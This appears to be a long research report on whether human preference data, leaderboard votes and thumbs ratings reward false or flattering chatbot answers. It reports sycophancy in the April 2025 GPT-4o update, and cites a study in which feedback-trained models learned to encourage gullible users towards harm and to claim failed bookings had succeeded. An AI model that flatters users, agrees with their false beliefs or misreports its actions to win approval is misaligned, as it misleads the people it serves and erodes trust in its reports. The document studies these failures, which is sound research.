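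The 30% also needs a baseline, because raters miss ordinary errors. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers planted one to three mistakes, such as a wrong name or date, in one of two long answers. Three human raters called an average of 18% of the pairs ties and picked the more accurate answer in 77% of the rest. A false response can therefore win nearly a quarter of non-tied comparisons even if no rater holds a misconception. To estimate the baseline, an auditor could label a second set of pairs containing obscure errors that few people would already believe. If obscure errors won 23% of comparisons and popular ones won 30%, belief in the popular errors could account for at most about seven percentage points.

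### Adjusting for length and style

False and true responses often differ in other ways that raters notice. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said they wanted with how they rated 29,347 responses. On average, participants scored the importance of factual, informative answers at 89 out of 100, just behind helpfulness. Yet length, formatting and refusal language were linked to ratings at least as strongly as the text features the researchers chose to represent factuality and six other qualities. Those features are crude, since counting words or matching patterns can't establish whether an answer is true. The result therefore doesn't show that participants ignored accuracy, but auditors could easily mistake the effects of length and style for raters' beliefs if they don't account for both.

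A standard adjustment is to fit a logistic regression to the useful pairs:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=a+b\,\Delta_{\text{length}}+c\,\Delta_{\text{style}}$$

Here $P$ is the chance that a rater chooses the false response, and each $\Delta$ is how much that response exceeds the other in length or in a style feature, such as the number of bullet points. When the two responses match in length and style, only $a$ remains. Suppose the false response wins 55% of comparisons but is usually longer, and the fitted value of $a$ is −0.41. The false response would then win only 40% of comparisons between responses of equal length and style. Training on such data would mainly teach a model to write longer answers, whether true or false.

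### Small checks of what raters chose

Two teams have checked facts in small samples of public preference data, though neither worked from a list of popular misconceptions.

In *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues examined HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic released from its early work with crowdworkers. They used an AI model to pick out mathematics questions, sampled 50 at random and checked the chosen responses. More than 40% were wrong. In one pair, the chosen response gave the square root of 9 as 3.16 and the rejected one gave it as 3.

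That example looks like a mistake by the rater, but in another pair both responses solved an equation incorrectly, so the rater had no right answer to choose. The researchers reported errors only in the chosen responses, but an auditor also needs to know how often the rejected responses were wrong to tell whether raters favoured errors. If 60% of them were, raters did better than chance even though many of their choices were false. The errors are also arithmetic slips by a weak early model rather than popular false beliefs, since hardly anyone believes that the square root of 9 is 3.16.

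Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, came closer to an audit of everyday facts. They examined 50 random conversations from PRISM and spent up to 30 minutes checking each factual claim. Most conversations concerned recommendations, feelings or opinions. Only 12 responses made factual claims, and nine of those responses contained at least one error. Some repeated "zombie statistics", false figures that even reputable sources pass on. Others gave a slightly wrong number or attributed an invented book title to a real author.

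In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. The researchers don't say how often users picked a more accurate one, so these cases don't show how common this is. They also don't report whether the two users believed the errors. But knowledge did matter in some conversations. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it invented something. Another asked whether COVID-19 vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. That user's belief seems to have affected their judgment of the answers. An audit would need to find the same link on a larger scale.

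### What the regression on HH-RLHF found

In 2023, alongside their experiment with persuasive falsehoods, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, more assertive or a better match for the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the raters' choices:

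$$P(A\text{ chosen over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i}}$$

The value of $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly raters favoured that feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs the researchers had set aside, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same dataset did.

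Matching the user's beliefs and being truthful both raised a response's chance of being chosen. Matching beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. With the first section's training settings, raising that chance from 50% to 56% would multiply an answer's odds by about 11.

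The regression can't show what happened when being truthful meant disagreeing with the user. It estimates an average effect for each feature and adds these effects together, and in many pairs the user was right or had expressed no factual view. The feature for matching the user also covered biases and preferences, so a response that suggested meatless recipes to a vegetarian could count as matching. Because GPT-4 judged which response was more truthful, any popular error it accepted would have counted as truth.

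### Agreement in three datasets

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to separate deserved agreement from sycophancy. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard now called Arena, and kept the about 41,800 in which the user had made at least one claim.

An AI grader first labelled the evidence for each claim. Under the team's definitions, "the Great Wall of China is visible from space" is invalid, "turmeric cures arthritis" is unsupported, and "remote work is more productive" is contested. The grader then placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement.

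The team took the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. In HH-RLHF, the chosen response was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs, equally agreeable in 39.6% and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points after rounding. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, where 70% of pairs were ties.

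| Gap in agreeableness, in percentage points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid claims of any kind, from users open to correction | +6.7 | −3.5 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

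Much of the preference for agreement was harmless, because raters liked responses that agreed with users who were right. They also tended to reject responses that wrongly challenged a user. In Chatbot Arena, the rejected response alone did this in 6.3% of pairs, and the chosen response alone did in 2.2%.

The team also used a stricter measure, which counts a response only if it agreed when it should have corrected or qualified the user's claim. In HH-RLHF, only the chosen response did this in 8.8% of pairs and only the rejected one did in 6.4%, a gap of 2.3 points. The gap was 2.0 points in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these datasets contain some pressure towards sycophancy, which depends on the subject, the user and the rating instructions. They add that a model trained on many deserved agreements might still learn to agree too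 readily, but they didn't train a model on the datasets to test this.

Community Alignment may differ from the other datasets because of how its creators produced the responses. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values. A religious and a secular reply to someone who is grieving can differ greatly without either one disputing anything the person said. Factual claims also appeared in fewer of the examples that the Meta team kept, 59% for Community Alignment compared with 92% for HH-RLHF.

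### False factual claims

The examples most relevant to misconceptions are those in which the user made a false factual claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't report the gap for these in any of the three full datasets. The closest figures in the table cover invalid claims from users open to correction, including claims about morals and about the users themselves. In Chatbot Arena, these users slightly preferred the less agreeable response, while raters in the other two datasets leaned toward the more agreeable one.

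Among American raters in Community Alignment, the team found that when a message contained factual claims and at least one invalid claim, the chosen response was more agreeable in 29.3% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.2%. This 10.1-point gap is much larger than the 1.5-point gap for the full dataset, which might suggest that Americans reward falsehoods more than other raters do.

The evidence for that is weak. The American figure covers 375 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about seven points. But the raters chose among four responses at a time, and each choice produced three pairs, so the 375 pairs come from only about 125 choices. If each choice counted once, the margin would be about 12 points and the true gap could be zero. The researchers also split the American pairs into 16 overlapping groups, with gaps ranging from −14.2 to +12.1 points, so one or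 two large gaps could easily arise by chance.

The comparison also mixes different kinds of claims. Among American raters, the gap for valid factual claims was only 3.4 points, mainly because 80% of those pairs were ties, compared with 52% for invalid claims. Excluding ties, Americans chose the more agreeable response about 60% of the time when the claim was invalid and 59% when it was valid. They seem to have had a similar mild preference for the more agreeable response in both cases, but the responses differed more when there was something to correct.

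A more agreeable response also doesn't necessarily repeat the falsehood. A gentle correction ranks as more agreeable than a blunt one, so a rater who knows that the Great Wall isn't visible from space could still add to the gap by preferring the gentler of two accurate replies. The stricter measure avoids this problem, but the team doesn't report it separately for factual claims.

### How far to trust the AI graders

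The team had two other AI models regrade many of the response pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Cohen's kappa is 0 when graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Between pairs of graders, kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.52 on whether a response agreed inappropriately, and from 0.29 to 0.41 on which of two responses was more agreeable. The main grader found inappropriate agreement in 42% of responses, while the other two found it in 31% and 32%.

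With that much disagreement, the labels on individual pairs are unreliable and small gaps are uncertain. The direction of the preference is more certain, because all three graders found that raters favoured the more agreeable response in all three datasets. Random labelling errors tend to shrink a gap, so the true preference for inappropriate agreement could be somewhat larger than two points.

A separate test compared the grading method with the majority verdict of three of the researchers. The two matched on 275 of 299 examples, and in the other 24 the method found inappropriate agreement but the majority did not. The researchers had discussed their disagreements before settling their verdicts, so the examples may have seemed more clear-cut than they would to people working alone. The test is also unlikely to reveal errors that graders and researchers share. If both believed a popular falsehood,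 they would label it valid and treat agreement with it as correct.

### Misconceptions that no user stated

Suppose one user writes, "Antibiotics will clear up my flu, won't they?" and another asks how to get over flu quickly. A response to either could recommend antibiotics. A rater might choose that response to the first user simply because it agrees with them. The second user made no claim, so a rater who prefers the false advice there probably believes it or doesn't notice it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would have dropped the second example because it has no user claim.

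The two cases can produce very different results even with the same raters. Suppose a quarter of a pool believes that antibiotics cure flu, and that raters follow their beliefs 90% of the time. When the false advice appears in a reply unprompted, it wins about 30% of comparisons. But people who state a misconception are much more likely than others to believe it. If 90% of them do, and they rate the replies to their own messages, the false advice wins 82% of those comparisons.

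HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena allow a rough check of that prediction because their raters generally wrote the messages themselves. In pairs where exactly one response agreed inappropriately, raters chose that response about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF and 55% in Chatbot Arena, far below 82%. Some raters may have tested the model with claims they didn't believe, and good corrections may have changed others' minds. Many of the claims weren't popular misconceptions, and grading errors pull the figures towards 50%. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how often raters follow their beliefs, but they don't support a rate as high as 90%.

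No published audit appears to have started from a list of misconceptions and counted how often human raters chose responses that repeated them when no user had stated them. One reason may be that public datasets contain few suitable pairs. If 12 in 50 conversations include a factual claim, as in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's sample, PRISM's roughly 8,000 conversations would contain about 1,900. If one in 50 of those concerned a listed misconception, an auditor would have 38 conversations. In many of them, every response would get the fact right, so raters would have no false response to choose.

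An auditor could pool several datasets to find more pairs, and each would add different information. PRISM's profiles and scores would show how strongly people from different backgrounds preferred a false response. In HelpSteer3, a rater who rejected a correction might have written that antibiotics do treat flu, which would make their belief clear. In Community Alignment, at least ten people rated each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so an auditor could see how raters split over the same text.

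Community Alignment also has raters in both India and the United States. The earlier estimates were that Indian graduates would prefer a false answer about antibiotics in 63% of comparisons, and American men in 48%. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 170 independent choices from each country. The auditor would first need to find responses that recommend antibiotics for a virus, which modern chatbots seldom do. Older datasets should contain more of these responses, but the raters for one of them, HH-RLHF, were mostly in the United States.

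## Votes on public chatbot leaderboards

Arena, the site behind the Chatbot Arena data, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was called LMArena for a time. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots, and votes for one or calls a tie. The site then reveals the chatbots' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes made before the names appear count towards the rankings.

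Arena turns the votes into scores with the same Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models. Each chatbot gets a single score based on thousands of votes on unrelated questions, so the score can't show whether the chatbot gained or lost by repeating a particular false claim.

### Who votes

Arena's voters are self-selected, and each person can vote as often as they like. Arena describes them as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. In June 2026 it reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. There is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because one of the site's modes has no voting. Users who vote may differ from those who don't.

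*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines one part of the site, where chatbots search the web before answering. In seven weeks, the researchers collected 12,652 votes and 24,069 conversations from 11,650 users in 136 countries. About 58% of the conversations were in English, 12% in Russian and 7% in Chinese. Users averaged about one vote each, so a handful of people probably had much less influence than in Anthropic's early pool, where about 20 raters supplied most of the data. The researchers acknowledge that the voters may not represent the wider population, and they didn't ask what voters believed about any question of fact.

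Voters also choose their own questions, sometimes about topics they already have a firm view on. Only 19% of the Search Arena prompts were simple factual lookups. Most asked for things like analysis, recommendations or guidance, where a false claim could appear in passing.

Unlike many contractors, leaderboard voters have no deadline. But they also have no guidelines and no pay to lose, and nobody asks them to check an answer before voting.

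### Training on votes and tuning for them

In September 2025, Arena began selling AI companies detailed analyses of how its users judge their models. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

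Some developers train directly on the votes, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron-Cascade 2. In October 2026 Arena described training image generators on 5 million votes combined with scores for meeting explicit criteria. One of these generators rose to second place on Arena's image leaderboard. LMArena has told visitors that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained" and which models companies release. Arena shares conversations with developers, but neither Arena nor the largest laboratories disclose how much those laboratories train on the votes.

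Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested how much training on Arena data could help a model. When they raised the share of that data in the training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard uses prompts from the site and an AI judge, so the experiment shows that a model can learn what wins this kind of comparison, but not whether its answers became more accurate. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

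A developer can also tune for votes without training on them, by testing many versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, luck alone would put the top one about two standard errors above its true score. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that this bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive. That is true of luck, but if a version came first because voters liked its longer or more cheerful answers, it would keep its lead as new votes arrived.

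In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on the LMArena leaderboard that ranked second but wasn't the version the public could download. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted by the blogger Willison, 2025). It released more than 2,000 of its comparisons, changed its rules and added the downloadable version, which came 32nd. The customised model's answers were long, chatty and full of emojis, but the two versions differed in more than style, so the 30-place gap doesn't measure the effect of style. Nobody has shown that the customised version told voters more popular falsehoods.

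### Citations that nobody checks

The Search Arena data give the best public evidence on how these voters treat facts. Miroyan and colleagues estimated how features of an answer were related to its chance of winning. The last column of the table converts each estimate into the share of comparisons an answer would win if it scored one unit higher on that feature, on the researchers' scale, than an otherwise evenly matched answer.

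| Feature that the answer has more of | Estimated weight | Comparisons it would win |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Citations of any kind | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 | 57% |
| Citations that contradict the claim | Not significant | – |

Irrelevant citations helped answers win votes almost as much as supporting ones did. In some of these cases, the chatbot had cited a loosely related page or overstated what the page said. Voters apparently took a citation as a good sign without opening the source.

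These are correlations, and an answer with many citations may also be more thorough. An AI system judged whether each citation supported its claim, in only about 800 conversations. A claim with an irrelevant citation can still be true. The figures are therefore good evidence that voters seldom check sources, but weak evidence that they choose false answers.

Answers citing blogs and social media also did a little better with voters than expected, and those citing Wikipedia did a little worse. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or out of date on current events, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that voters distrust encyclopedias.

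Another result is more favourable to the voters. The researchers compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with web search and one without, in the ordinary text arena and hid the citations. Neither version had a clear lead across all 544 comparisons, but voters significantly preferred the version with search on factual lookups. They may have recognised better information or liked the precise dates and figures that searching tends to produce.

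Voters also agreed fairly well with people who judged more carefully. Excluding ties, three experts who reviewed 100 Search Arena comparisons agreed with the voter 68% of the time. In the site's original 2024 paper, experts who looked things up agreed with voters in about 73% to 83% of comparisons between a strong model and a weaker one. These experts agreed with each other somewhat more often, and the researchers attributed most of the difference to voters overlooking factual errors.

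### Surge AI's audit

Surge AI judged the votes much more harshly, disagreeing with 52% of the 500 it reviewed from the leaderboard. If none of those votes were ties, the voters would have done no better than chance by Surge's standards. Surge doesn't say how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or how it treated ties. It also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells AI companies judgments from paid raters and criticises Arena for relying on unpaid ones.

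Its two published examples are easier to assess than the overall figure. In one, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area (117 square inches, compared with about 64). In the other, the winning answer said that Dorothy speaks a certain line in *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City, but she actually says it on arriving in Oz.

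Surge blames confident presentation for the cake-pan vote. That is plausible, but the voter may have been bad at geometry or liked something else about the answer. The film question could involve a false memory, though Surge offers no evidence that many people share it. Surge also says visitors vote after about two seconds but gives no timing data. The examples show that voters sometimes reward plain errors, but neither error is a known popular misconception.

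### Arena's corrections

Arena's main response to the criticism about presentation is *style control*, which adjusts the leaderboard's scores for differences in the length and formatting of answers. When Arena introduced the method in 2024, length affected votes far more than headings, lists or bold type did.

Style control removes the average advantage that length and layout give an answer in the rankings, but it doesn't help voters notice errors. Suppose two answers about flu have the same length and layout, and one recommends antibiotics. If most voters believe that antibiotics cure flu, the false answer still wins, and style control makes no adjustment because the styles match.

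Arena discards votes made after the models' names appear, and its founders also described a statistical test for voters with abnormal patterns. The test might catch a bot, but it would probably miss someone who sincerely believes a common myth, because that person votes like everyone else. Arena Expert, a category Arena analysed in December 2025, separates expert-level prompts from general ones. People who can write a specialist question about heart rhythms may well be better at judging the answers. But the category selects difficult questions, so it probably leaves out most everyday ones about colds, sugar or rent, where popular misconceptions are more likely to matter.

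In July 2026 Arena began to measure accuracy directly. It takes a random sample of comparisons and extracts the claims that a web search could settle. AI search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the answer with the higher average wins the factual comparison. Arena finds the scores that best fit both kinds of result by minimising

$$L=(1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}}+w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

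plus a small technical penalty. The two terms measure how badly the scores fit the votes and the factual comparisons, and $w$ is the weight given to facts, which Arena sets at 25%. An answer that makes no checkable claims ties with a mostly true one and beats a mostly false one. The votes are supposed to stop chatbots from exploiting this by saying nothing useful.

Visitors see the adjusted ranking only if they switch it on. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that a weight of 100% would favour empty answers, and warns that the fact-checking is "very pedantic". Some of the counted errors may be too small for a reasonable voter to care about.

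By July, the agents had checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 comparisons. In the text arena, answers averaged five checkable claims, and 87% of claims were true. If errors were spread evenly, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in bad answers, so the real share should be lower, but voters evidently still have many chances to miss an error.

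Arena found only a weak positive correlation between chatbots' scores from votes and their scores for accuracy, and calls the two "largely orthogonal". Most of the chatbots that voters ranked highest lost points as the weight on accuracy increased. This would happen with almost any two weakly related measures, because the leaders on one are unlikely to lead on the other too. Arena's correlation also uses overall scores for each chatbot, so it doesn't show how often voters chose the less accurate of two answers.

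Arena could measure how often popular misconceptions beat correct answers, because it has both the votes and the fact-checks. The published rates imply that its agents found nearly 250,000 false claims. If one in a thousand repeated a popular misconception while the opposing answer got the fact right, Arena would have about 250 relevant comparisons. That would be enough to estimate the rate to within about six percentage points. It would also be far more comparisons than an auditor could expect to find in a dataset such as PRISM.

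### Rankings from a balanced panel

Critics of Arena often propose replacing its volunteers with a more representative group. The recruitment company Prolific has tried this with a leaderboard called HUMAINE, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). Prolific paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain £9 an hour to compare 28 chatbots. The researchers recruited from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results to match census data. All three work for Prolific, which sells access to panels like this one.

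Participants chose their own topics and had to send at least three messages, each of which went to both chatbots. They then picked a winner, or declared a tie, overall and on four qualities. The task typically took about 15 minutes, so these judgments were probably less hasty than many on Arena.

Age made the biggest difference to the rankings. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for instance, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. A site with mostly young voters could therefore produce a different winner from one whose voters match the population.

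The researchers didn't check whether the answers were true, so these differences could come from tastes in tone and detail as easily as from beliefs. They also didn't balance the panel by education, which affects belief in several of the misconceptions in the earlier surveys. Health was the most common subject, at 13% of conversations, but the published results don't show whether any group was better at rejecting false medical claims.

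Participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on "trust, ethics and safety", a category that includes reliability, but in only 10% on the overall winner. So in at least 55% of comparisons, they picked an overall winner despite declaring a tie on trustworthiness. The chatbots may have been equally trustworthy in many of these conversations. But an ordinary conversation seems to give people, even a representative sample of them, many reasons to prefer one chatbot and few ways to tell which is more reliable.

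Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in HUMAINE but 13th on HELM, a set of technical tests. The two positions aren't directly comparable because HELM covers different tasks and a different list of models, but Petrova and colleagues present the difference as a gap between human preference and technical accuracy.

### Misconceptions or overlooked errors?

The evidence from leaderboards mainly suggests that voters overlook errors in attractive answers. They favour longer answers and reward citations without checking them. No published analysis links voters' false beliefs to their votes, and the errors in the known examples aren't common misconceptions. The closest evidence of such a link is the mild preference in the Chatbot Arena data for answers that wrongly agree with the user, which could also come from politeness or inattention.

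Because a leaderboard adds up votes across all prompts, style also affects a chatbot's score more than any single misconception does. Suppose one prompt in a thousand concerns the seasons, and a chatbot that gives the popular false explanation wins 58% of those comparisons instead of 42%. The falsehood raises its overall win rate by 0.016 percentage points, far too little for a developer to notice. By the Search Arena estimate, a one-unit lead in length raises the win rate by about eight percentage points, or 500 times as much. A company that picks the version with the best score therefore selects almost entirely for qualities that appear in most answers.

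A reward model trained on individual votes is given each question along with the voter's choice. It could learn that voters prefer the false explanation of the seasons even if the subject comes up too rarely to affect the leaderboard. Misconceptions among Arena's voters are therefore a greater concern in the preference data developers take from the site than in its published rankings.

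## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down from ordinary users

Leaderboard voters compare two answers, but ordinary chatbot users usually see only one, and most ignore the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath it. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat tool for software developers, 372 users rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Visitors to a research tool described in *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025) gave feedback more often, with 2,433 ratings on 30,200 questions, or about 8%.

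Unlike contractors, the few users who rate answers asked the question themselves, may have to act on the answer, and have no rating guidelines. *Constraining Participation* (2024), which surveyed ChatGPT users who had submitted feedback, argues that the design of feedback features amplifies some people's concerns and marginalises others'.

### From a click to a reward

A thumbs-up involves no rejected response, so a developer can't train on it exactly as it would on a comparison. Instead, the developer can train a reward model to predict how likely an answer is to get a positive reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the heart reactions that users left on about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. They labelled a million responses 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart, so an answer that got no reaction was treated as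 a negative example. They then trained a version of Llama on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts.

Reward models lose surprisingly little accuracy when they are trained on ratings of single answers instead of side-by-side comparisons. Han and colleagues split Anthropic's public helpfulness pairs into single responses labelled good or bad, and a reward model trained on these was only about 3% less accurate at ranking answers than one trained on the pairs.

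In a live test, the version with the most weight on heart reactions received 28% more of them, about 13 per 10,000 messages instead of 10. It also became more cheerful and scored lower on helpfulness. It sometimes said goodbye to people who weren't leaving, because users often put a heart on a farewell.

The reward model predicted hearts well, but the researchers found it poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. Such a model can't reliably reward a particular false belief, such as a wrong explanation of the seasons. However, users had also put hearts on factual answers they thought were correct, so a better reward model trained on the same clicks might learn what those users believe.

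### The person who asks

The figures in this example are invented. A thousand users ask a chatbot whether antibiotics will cure their flu, and 60% of them believe they will. An answer satisfies the users who already agree with it and contradicts the rest, and 3% of each group rate it. The second half of the table changes only the share of users who believe antibiotics will work.

| Askers who hold the misconception | The chatbot's answer | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Approval |
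|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Corrects it | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| 60% | Agrees with it | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| 90% | Corrects it | 3 | 27 | 10% |
| 90% | Agrees with it | 27 | 3 | 90% |

People who know that antibiotics don't work against viruses have little reason to ask an AI about taking them for a viral infection, so people who believe they do work may well ask more often. If 60% of the public but 90% of askers hold this misconception, believers are six times as likely to ask as non-believers. At that ratio, most askers would hold any belief shared by more than one in seven people. About a quarter of Americans lean towards the claim that vaccines cause autism, so user feedback would then be more likely to reward that claim than contractors' ratings would.

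Rating one answer at a time also increases the false answer's lead. Suppose a reward model scores each answer by the logarithm of its odds of getting a thumbs-up rather than a thumbs-down. With 60% believers, the agreeing answer leads by

$$\ln\frac{18}{12}-\ln\frac{12}{18}\approx0.81$$

If the same people had compared the two answers side by side and followed their beliefs, the lead would have been half that, about 0.41. With 90% believers, thumbs ratings produce a lead of 4.4.

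A general tendency to complain doesn't change this lead. If contradicted users were twice as likely to press a button as satisfied ones, both answers would get twice as many thumbs-down, and the gap between their scores would stay the same. But if believers pressed a button twice as often as other people, whichever answer they saw, the lead with 60% believers would rise from 0.81 to 2.2.

Real users are probably less rigid than these. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, people chose the response that wrongly agreed with them only 55 to 58% of the time. But those people could compare two responses, which a user who sees only the false answer can't do.

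### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the chatbot's memory, and used fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user feedback had probably amplified the sycophancy. OpenAI didn't report results for a version without the thumbs reward, so its account doesn't show how much that reward contributed.

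The example above shows how an added reward can overpower the main one. Suppose a developer adds the two together:

$$r_{\text{total}}=r_{\text{main}}+w\,r_{\text{users}}$$

If the main reward favours the correction by 1 and the weight $w$ is 0.3, thumbs ratings from a group in which 60% believe the false answer reduce that lead by 0.24, and the correction still scores higher. If 90% believe it, the ratings take off 1.3, and the false answer scores higher. A developer who chose the weight by testing it on ordinary questions might not notice this reversal.

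OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of signal. It tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. If users reward flattery during training, their approval in a trial is unlikely to expose it.

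This evidence concerns flattery and emotional validation. OpenAI didn't report that the update repeated popular misconceptions more often, and its published account doesn't measure factual errors.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That might discourage flattery that people come to regret. It would do less to discourage the false belief that antibiotics treat flu, because someone who takes them usually recovers within a week or two anyway and may credit the chatbot's advice. OpenAI later promised to treat hallucination and unreliability as reasons to block a release, which is more relevant to false claims.

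OpenAI doesn't appear to have said since then whether it still uses thumbs ratings in a reward. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all say they use feedback to improve and monitor their products. But a company can use ratings to find bugs or compare versions without training a model on them.

### Telling each user what they want to hear

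Users reveal a good deal about themselves while chatting, whereas contractors usually rate conversations that contain no information about them. Training on user feedback can therefore teach a model to treat people differently based on what they reveal.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on ratings from users simulated by AI models. In conversations modelled on therapy, some of the simulated users were gullible and approved of encouragement to do harmful things, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to give them this encouragement while giving the others appropriate advice.

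In the flu example, a chatbot that told the 600 believers they were right and told the other 400 the truth would get 30 thumbs-up and no thumbs-down. A tester who asked neutrally about antibiotics might never see the false answer. Standard tests also often missed the harm in the experiment, because the harmful models scored about the same on sycophancy and toxicity as they had before training.

Williams and colleagues didn't test popular misconceptions. In the closest scenario, the model answered political questions and learned to agree more strongly with users' opinions, however extreme. In another, the model learned to say that a ticket booking had succeeded when the booking system had returned an error that the user couldn't see. The simulated users held no false belief beforehand, and they rewarded the lie because they couldn't check it. When the researchers used an AI judge to remove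 harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of travelling.

The researchers built these scenarios to see whether such behaviour could emerge, and no real person rated the answers. The results show what this kind of training can do when some users reward bad answers, but they don't measure how many real users do so.

### What feedback logs show about facts

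The largest study of real thumbs ratings comes mainly from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran AI classifiers over more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief because of Claude, the share of thumbs-up was above average, since they didn't know the belief was false and had no reason to complain. Many users who had acted against their own values on Claude's advice said they regretted it, so the share of thumbs-up in those interactions was well below average.

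The false beliefs in this study were mostly unlike the ones in public surveys. Examples from Claude's ordinary traffic included elaborate conspiracy theories, such as the belief that intelligence agencies were watching the user. Severe risks of this kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. When the risk was moderate or severe, users often sought validation, which fits the idea that believers are more likely to ask. But the researchers selected for that risk, so those conversations aren't evidence of how often believers ask about ordinary facts.

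The thumbs ratings also applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a correction. But Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that one of Anthropic's preference models was more neutral than the raw ratings would suggest. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers of this general kind, such answers became neither much more nor much less common.

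Because so few people press the buttons, researchers also look for feedback in what users write next. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and classed about 82% as neutral and 17% as negative. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them, a much higher share. They counted rephrased requests and requests for more information as negative feedback, which may explain much of the difference.

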